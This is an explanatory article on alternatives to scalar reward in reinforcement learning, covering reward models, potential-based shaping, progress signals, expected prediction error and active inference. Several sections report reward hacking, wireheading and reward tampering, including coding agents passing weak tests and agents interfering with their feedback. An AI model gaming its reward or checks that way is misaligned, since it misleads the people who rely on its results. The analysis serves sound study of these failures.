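# Alternatives to scalar reward for guiding AI agents toward goals

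## Scalar reward and the ways agents exploit it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step or at the end of a task, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward in future attempts. Researchers have used this method to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, assistants and coding agents built on large language models.

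A well-known weakness of scalar reward is that it is usually a proxy for what the designer wanted. Where the two differ, training favours behaviour that increases the reward. Researchers in neuroscience, control and AI safety have therefore proposed ways to guide agents that don't rely on maximising a single quantity. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of the standard formalism, which has few parts.

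### States, actions, returns and values

Suppose a delivery robot is in a row of four rooms, with a desk in room 4. The state is the room the robot is in. In every state it has two actions, moving one room forward or waiting. It receives a reward of 10 when it reaches the desk, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. This is a scalar reward, meaning a single number at each step. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always move" or "toss a coin between moving and waiting."

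Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones marked down:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in room 1 and always moves collects 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. From room 2 the return is 9, and from room 3 it is 10. A robot that waits one step in room 1 gets 7.29. With γ = 1, a robot that waits a thousand steps before setting off earns the same 10 as one that goes straight to the desk. A designer who wanted a prompt delivery has then failed to specify it, even though the code has no bugs.

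In many algorithms, the robot learns these figures by estimating, for each state, the discounted reward it will collect from there. Suppose its estimate is 6 for room 2 and 10 for room 3, and it moves from room 2 to room 3 and receives no reward. Based on this move, room 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 3 more than predicted. This difference is called the prediction error, and the algorithm reduces it by moving the old estimate part of the way toward 9 (halfway would be 7.5). If the robot keeps moving, its estimates settle at 8.1, 9 and 10.

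So Room 3 has a high value but no reward. Reward marks what the designer wants for its own sake, while value also covers whatever leads to it. Confusing the two can ruin an agent, as an example below shows.

### The reward hypothesis

The standard justification for using a single number as reward is the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2004. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be regarded as maximising the expected value of the accumulated sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

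Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself. Whether real goals meet those conditions is still in dispute. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only concerns what rewards can express. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can write down the right reward for a given job, or that an agent trained on the right reward will do the job.

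People don't seem to start from a fixed reward either. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that a person's current goal determines what counts as rewarding. For example, how satisfied runners are after a marathon depends on the finishing time they had set themselves. In AI, by contrast, an engineer normally fixes the reward function first, and any goal the agent has must come from it.

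### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to supply a reward is to write it by hand. This is easy in chess. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else, which captures what the player wants. Writing a reward quickly gets harder outside games. A reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) observes that it is not clear how to construct one.

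For some tasks, a program can check the result even though nobody can easily demonstrate the steps. It can compare a maths answer with the known one or run tests on a code patch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, bases its whole approach on rewards from such checks, known as verifiable rewards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used them for a short final stage on about 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 then applied them to reasoning problems on a large scale.

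*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of scoring answers with a direct check is that no learned model is involved in the scoring. The one remaining way to fail that it names is an answer that passes the check without being correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a correct program must pass the public unit tests, but a program that passes them may still be incorrect. A fail is therefore far more trustworthy than a pass, yet ordinary training rewards passes.

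A rubric falls between a strict checker and human judgement. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge model marks each criterion on a list as met or not met. The training code adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, some of them negative, and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives 5 points for the right dose and 3 for naming the side effects, and takes off 2 for an invented citation. An answer with the right dose and an invented citation scores (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. An answer that names the side effects but never mentions the dose scores 3/8, which is also 0.375. The judge marked different criteria as met for each answer, but the learning algorithm receives only the score, so it treats the two answers as equally good.

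Where no checker exists, designers use a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to output a score that serves as the reward. Christiano and colleagues showed how to make this work with deep networks. While an agent played an Atari game or controlled a simulated robot, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the one they preferred. At the same time, the reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

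The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) is the score of clip A, added up over its length, then the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an option's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The algorithm fits the network by minimising −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over all recorded pairs. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when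 the difference is obvious.

For language models, people compare whole answers to a prompt instead of clips. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score, usually for the complete answer and with no discounting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that InstructGPT, an early case, used 33,000 prompts with compared answers to train the reward model, then 31,000 prompts to train the language model against it. Designers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because too much training against a reward model can raise the score while the answers get worse.

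A reward model learns what people chose, which isn't always what was good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The reward model then learns to give confident answers higher scores.

### Reward hacking and wireheading

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure while failing at what the designers wanted. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Everitt and Hutter, 2018, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*).

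A nearly right reward does not always produce nearly right behaviour, as Van Roy shows with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state where nothing happens. Occasionally it moves to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can go on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the start. If the goal gives a reward of 20 and the wait in the common state averages 100 steps, an agent that always goes on to the goal receives a net reward of 19 per round of about 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

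Now the designer notices that the intermediate state lies on the way to the goal and, mistaking its value for reward, replaces its penalty of 1 with a small reward of 1. Going on to the goal earns 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays there and never reaches the goal again. Under the original reward it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

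Agents also exploit rewards outside toy examples. Van Roy recounts an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared clips, a reward model learned from their choices, and the trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that people prefer clips in which the player is getting closer to the key, and the reward model can't distinguish "this is good" from "this leads somewhere good". That seems right, and it means that honest and sensible judges can produce a reward that an agent will exploit. Coding agents that exploit weak tests are a more recent example of the same failure.

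Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the channel that measures or delivers its reward. The name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which Olds and Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch them on by pressing a button. The rats kept pressing and forgot to eat and sleep. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a software counterpart. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly.

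Everitt and colleagues call the wider problem reward tampering, which includes an agent interfering with the human feedback or sensor data used to compute its reward. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. An agent has an incentive to tamper whenever it can raise the observed reward by doing so. A better reward function would have got the player off the ladder, but even a perfect one leaves the incentive to wirehead, because that incentive doesn't depend on how well the designer wrote the function.

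### What trains the agent, what it pursues and what it consults

To say that an agent "maximises reward" can mean at least three things, and arguments about alternatives to reward often slide between them.

One concerns the signal that trains the agent. For the delivery robot that is the 10 points at the desk.

Another question is what the trained agent pursues. Suppose that after training someone moves the desk to room 2. The robot, whose estimates depend only on the room it is in, drives past the desk and stops in room 4. During training the desk was in room 4, so no reward could have distinguished a robot that heads for desks from one that heads for room 4. Everitt and colleagues describe this split using terms from earlier work by Hubinger and others. Outer alignment concerns the training process, and inner alignment concerns the resulting model, which may have its own objective. They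 note that their remedies for tampering address only outer alignment.

The robot chooses actions using its value estimates, so it would behave the same if the designer switched the reward off and stopped the learning. Similarly, a language model trained against a reward model normally runs without it once training ends. Everitt and Hutter distinguish such model-free agents, which act on learned values, from model-based agents, which keep an explicit model of their environment and plan with it. A model-based robot with a current map and the stored goal "reach the desk" would have gone to room 2.

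The alternatives to scalar reward change different parts of this arrangement, and some change more than one. Progress signals measure how fast the agent is nearing a goal rather than how good its current state is. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, replaces the reward with a probability distribution over preferred outcomes, and the agent acts to make its observations match that distribution. In a goal hierarchy, higher goals set the targets or weights of lower ones. In the versions relevant here, each weight is a precision, the inverse of a variance. Vector rewards keep a separate number for each objective, which avoids the information lost by adding scores together in the medical rubric. An aspiration is a target level or range that the agent tries to meet but not exceed. Explicit goals are stored in a form that people can read and edit, and the agent consults them while it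 acts.

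## Rewarding progress toward a goal, from the 1990s to expected prediction error

The Atari player that stayed at the top of its ladder was collecting reward for being near the key. A progress signal would have rewarded it only for getting nearer. In 1990, the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed that feelings come from a signal of this kind. In their account, a person with a goal runs two feedback processes. One compares the present situation with the goal and guides action to close the gap. The other produces feelings by comparing how fast the gap is closing with a speed the person considers adequate. A student who has 40 pages left to write and finishes five a day may therefore feel better than one who has 10 pages left and has written nothing all week. *Understanding Affect, Stress, and Well-being within a Self-Regulation Framework*, a later chapter on stress at work,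 uses the same idea, with fast progress bringing positive feelings and slow progress or none causing distress.

Some models of bodily needs also reward a change in state rather than the state itself. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Molinaro and Collins describe in their review, the reward for a meal is how much closer it brings the body to its set point. If the set point is zero hunger and a burger reduces hunger from 10 to 3, the reward is 7, and the reward for a second burger can be at most 3.

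### Learning progress

Around the same time, AI researchers began to use progress to drive exploration. From 1991 on, Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on agents that use their prediction errors to decide what to explore. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent that looks for situations in which its predictions are improving. The rate of this improvement is called learning progress.

Suppose an agent can watch static on a screen, practise juggling or flip a light switch. Its prediction error stays at 0.9 for the static however long it watches, falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in a week for juggling, and is close to 0 from the start for the switch. An agent that seeks high error will watch the static forever, and one that seeks low error will flip the switch forever. An agent that seeks a falling error will practise juggling until it stops improving. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*,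 calls the focus on falling error an important insight of the early work, since agents that pursue the error itself get stuck in highly unpredictable places.

Learning progress is different from progress toward a goal. A delivery robot on a familiar route gets closer to its destination with every move but learns nothing. Rewarding learning progress helps an agent decide what to practise, while rewarding progress toward a goal is meant to help it finish a particular task. An experiment from 1998 shows how rewarding progress toward a goal can go wrong.

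### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it first reaches the goal, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A common remedy is shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to the passage reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

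If an agent gets 1 point for each metre it moves toward the goal and loses nothing when it moves away, a loop that takes it 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal 50 metres away earns 50 points, once. The circling agent has 60 points after six laps and can keep going. Adding a bonus for arriving wouldn't fix this, because without discounting or a time limit, the circling agent would eventually earn more, however large the bonus.

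*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts a similar case, in which a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. As with the bicycle, the agent was rewarded for something that usually accompanies success but that it could repeat without succeeding.

### Potential-based shaping

The designer can fix the bicycle's reward by also subtracting 1 point for each metre of retreat, so that the lap earns 10 − 10 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalized this fix in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

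The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that it is −50 at the start and 0 at the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, moving from 50 metres to 40 earns −40 + 50 = 10 points, and moving back costs 10. To see what the bonuses do over a whole run, add them up with the usual discounting:

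$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state along the way appears twice, once with a plus when the agent enters the state and once with a minus when it leaves, so these terms cancel. The first term on the right is 0 if the run ends at a goal with potential 0. In a run that never ends, discounting shrinks it toward 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. If V(s) is the value of a policy under the original reward, its value under the shaped reward is therefore

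$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, including bad ones. Shaping changes the value of all policies from a given state by the same amount, so the best and nearly best policies remain so.

Discounting makes the result less obvious. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose bicycle stands still 50 metres from the goal receives a bonus of 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 at every step. The discounted sum of these bonuses, 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …, is 50, the same as for an agent that rides to the goal from there. The bonuses therefore give idling no advantage, and the agent that rides to the goal also gets the reward for arriving.

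Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based bonus may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced well-known shaping failures to bonuses that were not potential-based.

Under their theorem, potential-based shaping stops the progress signal from adding a new way to hack the reward, but it doesn't remove any that were already there. The delivery robot that could wait a thousand steps without penalty when γ = 1 can still do so after shaping, since waiting leaves its potential unchanged and earns a bonus of 0.

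### Choosing a potential

Any potential is safe in this sense, but a good one makes learning much easier. The ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy. The shaped value of every state is then 0, the best move earns 0 on average, and any mistake immediately earns less than 0 on average. A designer who already knew these values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess.

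Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such guesses. In one test, an agent had to cross a square grid and received a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. Ten squares from the goal, it is −12.5, roughly the total reward the agent will receive on the rest of the trip. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. There the potential also depended on how many flags the agent had collected, so picking up a flag raised it only if that flag was next in order.

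Many algorithms keep a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as an agent without bonuses whose estimates start at the potential. So the potential serves as an initial estimate, which the agent corrects through experience.

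An initial estimate of progress can be badly wrong. Designers of navigation tasks often use straight-line distance because it requires no map of the walls. If a robot is 2 metres from its goal but must travel 30 metres around a wall to reach it, it will receive a series of negative bonuses before it gets any closer. Going around is still the best policy, but the agent may take a long time to find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) makes this point in its title. The theorem guarantees that the bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but not that they speed up learning.

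The cancellation above relied on the final potential being 0 or discounted away, but training code often cuts off a run after a fixed number of steps. If the code then treats the last state as having potential 0 when its real potential is −50, the agent receives a bonus of 50 for being there at the cut-off. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this failure in a grid world with badly biased potentials. Some runs got stuck moving in and out of a non-goal square where an earlier run had been cut off.

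### Expected prediction error

In all these cases a designer chooses both the goal and the potential. In *Subjective functions*, Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, asks how an agent could choose its own goals. He proposes a "subjective function," an objective whose definition depends on features of the agent. With an ordinary reward, two robots that reach the same desk both get 10 points, even if they expected different results. Under Gershman's proposal their scores would differ, because each robot measures its result against its own expectations.

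The agent picks a goal state g and gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. It also has an estimate V̂ of each state's value. At every step it computes the prediction error:

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Most algorithms use this error only to correct the estimate. Gershman puts it in the place of the reward. His agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted prediction errors, which he calls the expected prediction error, U. While the agent compares policies, it has to hold the estimate fixed, or at least let it change very slowly. The sum then collapses in the same way as the sum of shaping bonuses, because every estimate after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

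$$U(s) = V(s) - \hat V(s)$$

Expected prediction error is the value that a policy actually achieves minus the value that the agent already expects.

The delivery robot example again uses four rooms and γ = 0.9. Gershman gives the reward for being in the goal state, not for moving into it, so the reward is discounted three times from room 1, and that room's true value is 0.9³ = 0.729. Suppose the robot's estimates for the four rooms are too low, at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If it goes straight to the desk, its errors are as follows.

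| Step | Prediction error | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.0400 |
| Room 2 to room 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.0270 |
| Room 3 to room 4 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.02 | 0.0162 |
| At the desk | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.1458 |
| Total | | 0.2290 |

The total equals 0.729 − 0.5, whatever the middle estimates are. After enough trips, the estimate for room 1 reaches 0.729, and the progress signal for the same trip is then 0.

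### The same best policy

The prediction error is the reward for reaching the goal plus γV̂(s′) − V̂(s). The second part is the bonus of Ng and colleagues with the value estimate V̂ as the potential Φ, so U = V − V̂ is the same formula as V′ = V − Φ. If the goal and the estimate do not change, an agent that maximises expected prediction error therefore has the same best policy as one that maximises value.

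This conflicts with part of Gershman's own description. He writes that an agent with a perfect estimate will not try to reach states it already knows to be valuable, and that someone who has reached the end of a maze has no interest in walking it again. Suppose the robot's estimate for room 1 is exactly 0.729. Going straight to the desk gives U = 0, waiting one step first gives 0.656 − 0.729 = −0.073, and never going gives −0.729. Every alternative to going straight scores below zero, so the robot will make the familiar trip whenever it can, even though it gets no positive score for doing so.

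The same reasoning applies to Gershman's refinement, the mixture αV + (1 − α)U, where α is the weight on plain value and lies between 0 and 1. The mixture equals V − (1 − α)V̂, so every α leads to the same best policy as long as the goal and the estimate stay fixed.

As a rule for choosing actions, expected prediction error is close to what many reinforcement learning agents already train on. Many algorithms adjust a policy according to the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Gershman points out that the advantage equals the expected prediction error for a single step. Generalized advantage estimation, a widely used method for estimating the advantage, adds up the errors of later steps with a weight λ, and at λ = 1 it produces an estimate of his U.

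### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman's proposal makes a difference when the agent chooses its goal. The agent picks the goal with the highest expected prediction error from its current state, assuming it then follows the best policy for that goal. The subtracted amounts no longer cancel, because the agent has a different estimate for each goal.

Suppose the robot can choose between the familiar desk in the next room, a storeroom it has rarely visited and an office it cannot enter. The desk is worth 0.9 and the robot expects 0.9. The storeroom is worth 0.729 and it expects 0.5. The office is worth 0 and it expects 0.1. The progress scores are 0, 0.229 and −0.1, so the robot chooses the storeroom. Once it has learned the way there, the storeroom also scores 0 and the robot looks for something new. A robot that chose its goals by value would go to the desk every time. With the mixture,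 the choice now depends on α. The robot prefers the storeroom when α is below about 0.57 and the desk when it is above. Gershman's picture of someone losing interest in a solved maze fits this choice between goals much better than it fits the choice of a policy.

Older methods often used the size of the prediction error without its sign, so they favored a goal that turned out 0.3 worse than expected as much as one that turned out 0.3 better. This is reasonable for an agent whose only objective is to learn, since both outcomes are informative. Gershman keeps the sign, and his agent pursues only goals that it expects to turn out better than its estimate.

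The word "expects" raises a difficulty, because to compute U the robot must know that the storeroom is worth 0.729, and if it knew that, it would have no reason to keep an estimate of 0.5. It needs a second, more accurate source of information. One option is to learn the errors directly. The Positive Error Bias algorithm, which Parker and Sheppard published in 2025, estimates the expected prediction error of each action and favours actions with high estimates. Gershman names it as the closest relative of his idea. He also concedes that the agent may not know the best policy for a goal it has never pursued and will have to use a substitute, such as its policy for the current goal. *Subjective functions* contains no experiments, and Gershman says the idea is not fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

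Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy for a given goal unchanged, but this guarantee does not cover how an agent chooses its goals. A robot that picks its own goals by expected surprise will stop making deliveries once it has mastered them, unless the designer fixes the goal or puts enough weight on value. An agent might also game its own progress estimate.

### Evidence from people

Gershman supports his proposal mainly with findings from psychology. In a 2014 gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were from moment to moment. People also get used to good outcomes and tend to prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments add up to less. In a study of 4- and 5-year-olds by Chu and Schulz, most children told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but children invited to play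 a game to get the pencil preferred the ones they had to jump for. Gershman interprets this to mean that play changes the goal and that children then pursue the new goal efficiently.

Gershman's explanation of why people avoid information is weaker. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Gershman writes that expected prediction error is positive when estimates are too optimistic, but in his own equation it is negative. For example, a true value of 0.729 and an estimate of 0.9 give −0.171. He also suggests that people put off expected bad news for as long as possible. Bad news does produce a negative error, but according to the equation, delay doesn't help. If someone values a future reward at 0.81 and it will never come, learning this now produces an error of −0.81. One step later the estimate has grown to 0.9, because the reward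 seems closer, and an error of −0.9 discounted by 0.9 is again −0.81, so something else must explain the avoidance.

*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on how people choose goals. In its experiment, 175 undergraduates played alchemists learning to brew potions in an online game. On each of 144 trials, a player chose one of six potions, picked ingredients in some order and found out whether the recipe was right. Some potions needed two of four ingredients, which allows 12 sequences, and others needed all four, which allows 24. Players received no reward for a successful potion, so the choice of what to work on was up to them.

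The study compared two kinds of progress. Ordinary learning progress measures changes in performance, so it stays at 0 until the first success. But someone trying every combination on a lock gets closer to opening it with each failure. Molinaro and colleagues call this latent learning progress. They measured it as the share of sequences a player had not yet tried for a potion, and set it to 0 once the player found the recipe. A four-ingredient potion has 24 possible sequences, so the measure is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75 after 6 different failed attempts and 0.25 after 18.

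They then fitted five models, all of which included past performance, to the players' choices. The model that added latent progress explained the choices best, with an average responsibility of 0.63, which is roughly the share of players whose behaviour it explained best. A version that also included whether one potion's recipe built on another's had 0.22, the model with ordinary learning progress had 0.12, and the model with performance alone had 0.00. Players succeeded less often with four-ingredient potions than with two-ingredient ones (33% against 51% of attempts) but chose each four-ingredient potion more often (19% against 15% of the time).

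On average, players favoured potions that they still performed badly on and for which few sequences remained. This is good evidence that people notice progress before it shows up in their results. Despite its name, the measure records how far a player is from the solution rather than how quickly that distance is shrinking, so it doesn't test Carver and Scheier's claim about speed. The study didn't test Gershman's formula either. The game also suited the latent measure unusually well, since each failure reliably ruled out one recipe. Molinaro and colleagues say that their definition is specific to this task and that artificial agents will need a more general one. Players also differed, and a group of eight kept returning to a few potions they could already make.

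### Progress rewards for language models

A language model that solves a maths problem in twenty steps faces the same shortage of feedback as in the bicycle task. If a checker marks only the final answer, the training algorithm gets no direct information about which steps helped. A process reward gives each step its own score. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of ending with a correct answer. To estimate this chance, they used a separate model from the one in training, called the prover. The prover completes the solution many times from the same point, and the estimate is the fraction of its answers that are correct.

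Suppose the prover reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts from the problem statement alone. After a helpful first step it succeeds in 50%, so the step scores 0.2. A second step that restates the first leaves the rate at 50% and scores 0, even though the solution so far is good. A sign error then lowers the rate to 20% and scores −0.3, and correcting it returns the rate to 50% and scores 0.3. If the designer counted only gains, as in the bicycle experiment, the model could collect points by making mistakes and fixing them. A prover that almost always succeeds, or almost never does, gives nearly every step a score near 0.

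These scores are again differences in potential, with the prover's success rate as the potential. Over a whole solution they add up to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the final answer is correct and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 if it is wrong. The gap is always 1, the same as if the checker had scored only the answer, so exact progress scores help the model learn which steps to take without changing which solutions are best. This may not hold when a network predicts the scores. If the network estimates the change at each step directly, its errors may not cancel, and a model may find loops of steps that keep earning points. Even exact scores depend on what the checker accepts, so if a coding model writes a step that exploits a weak test, the step counts as progress because it raises the chance of passing.

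## Active inference: preferred outcomes in place of rewards, from 2009

All the progress signals above start from a reward, which either a designer supplies or the agent attaches to a goal of its own. Active inference starts from expectations instead. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, questioned whether an agent needs a reward at all. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, had developed a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to keep its errors small. An agent can reduce an error by changing its prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. An agent whose model predicts that it will usually be at the top of a hill will try to get there.

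The argument begins with living things. A fish spends its life in a narrow range of conditions and soon dies outside them, so being out of water is a very improbable state for a fish. In information theory, the surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o), where P(o) is its probability under the agent's model. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. An agent that keeps its average surprise low stays within conditions that are probable under its model.

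To calculate surprise exactly, the agent would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It therefore minimises an upper bound, the variational free energy:

$$F = -\ln P(o) + D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big]$$

Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s of the world, expressed as a probability distribution, and P(s | o) is the belief that exact Bayesian reasoning would produce. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 only if they are equal. The agent can lower F through perception, which improves its belief, or through action, which changes what it senses.

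### The car on the hill

Friston and colleagues tried this on a standard control problem. A car has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb from the valley. It must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum, which takes it away from the goal. A bonus for getting closer to the goal would at first discourage this manoeuvre.

The car received no reward. The researchers built a training environment with extra forces that carried it to the hilltop, and they tuned these forces until its long-run distribution of positions and speeds came close to the one they wanted. For 16 trials, the agent could not act and learned how the forces brought the car back after random pushes knocked it off the hilltop. The researchers then removed the forces, stopped the learning and let the agent control the engine. Its model still predicted that the car would roll back, gather speed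 and climb, so the agent used the engine to make that happen. It did the same in a simulated gust of wind, treating the wind's effect as another error to cancel.

The forces used in training were already a solution to the control problem, and the agent only had to reproduce it. Friston and colleagues concede that one could say they had done all the hard work themselves. They answer that the agent never has to optimise a policy, because "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent." That description is fair. The experiment shows that expectations can replace a reward, but it gives no reason to think that a designer will find expectations easier to specify than a reward.

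### The discrete version, step by step

Early active inference models described continuous movement. Most later work on decisions uses discrete time steps and gives the agent's preferences their own distribution. In this version, a policy is a sequence of actions the agent is considering, such as "go to the cue, then to the left arm."

*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the approach with a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat starts in the centre. Food is in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm once it has entered. If it considers the two food locations equally likely, it proceeds as follows.

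1. The observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state, where a state combines the rat's location with the food's. The cue is always correct. The rat finds food 98% of the time in the right place and 2% of the time in the wrong one.
2. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. In this maze every permitted move succeeds, and the food stays where it is.
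3. The preference distribution, P\*, gives every outcome a probability that expresses how much the agent wants it. The researchers set its logarithms, up to a constant, at 3 for food, −3 for an empty arm and 0 for anything else. Scaled to add up to 1 over the seven possible outcomes, this gives 46% for food on each side, 0.1% for each empty arm and 2.3% for each of the other three.
4. The agent infers its present state by combining its earlier belief with what it observes. At the start, the rat knows that it is in the centre and gives each food location 50%.
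5. For each policy, the agent predicts the states and outcomes that would follow and gives the policy a score, the expected free energy G. Lower scores are better.
6. The agent converts the scores into probabilities, chooses an action, observes the result and returns to step 4.

The preference distribution is unusual because it uses the same mathematics for wanting something as for expecting it. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (2020). The model treats preferred sensations as likely, so actions that lead to them become more plausible.

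### Expected free energy

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, break the score down into risk, ambiguity and novelty. For one future step t, with preferences over outcomes, it is

$$G_t(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o_t \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(o_t)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_t \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o_t \mid s_t)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[Q(\theta \mid o_t, s_t)\,\|\,Q(\theta)]\big]}_{\text{novelty}}$$

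and the agent adds these scores up over the steps of the policy π.

Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. For a rat that is certain to find food on the left, the risk is −ln 0.464 = 0.77. If the rat is certain to find the left arm empty, the risk is 6.77.

Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. Friston and colleagues give the example of a noisy restaurant, where it is hard to tell what is going on from the sounds.

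Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about its observation and transition models (θ in the formula). It has a minus sign, so trying something unfamiliar lowers the score. In the maze it is 0 because the rat already knows the odds.

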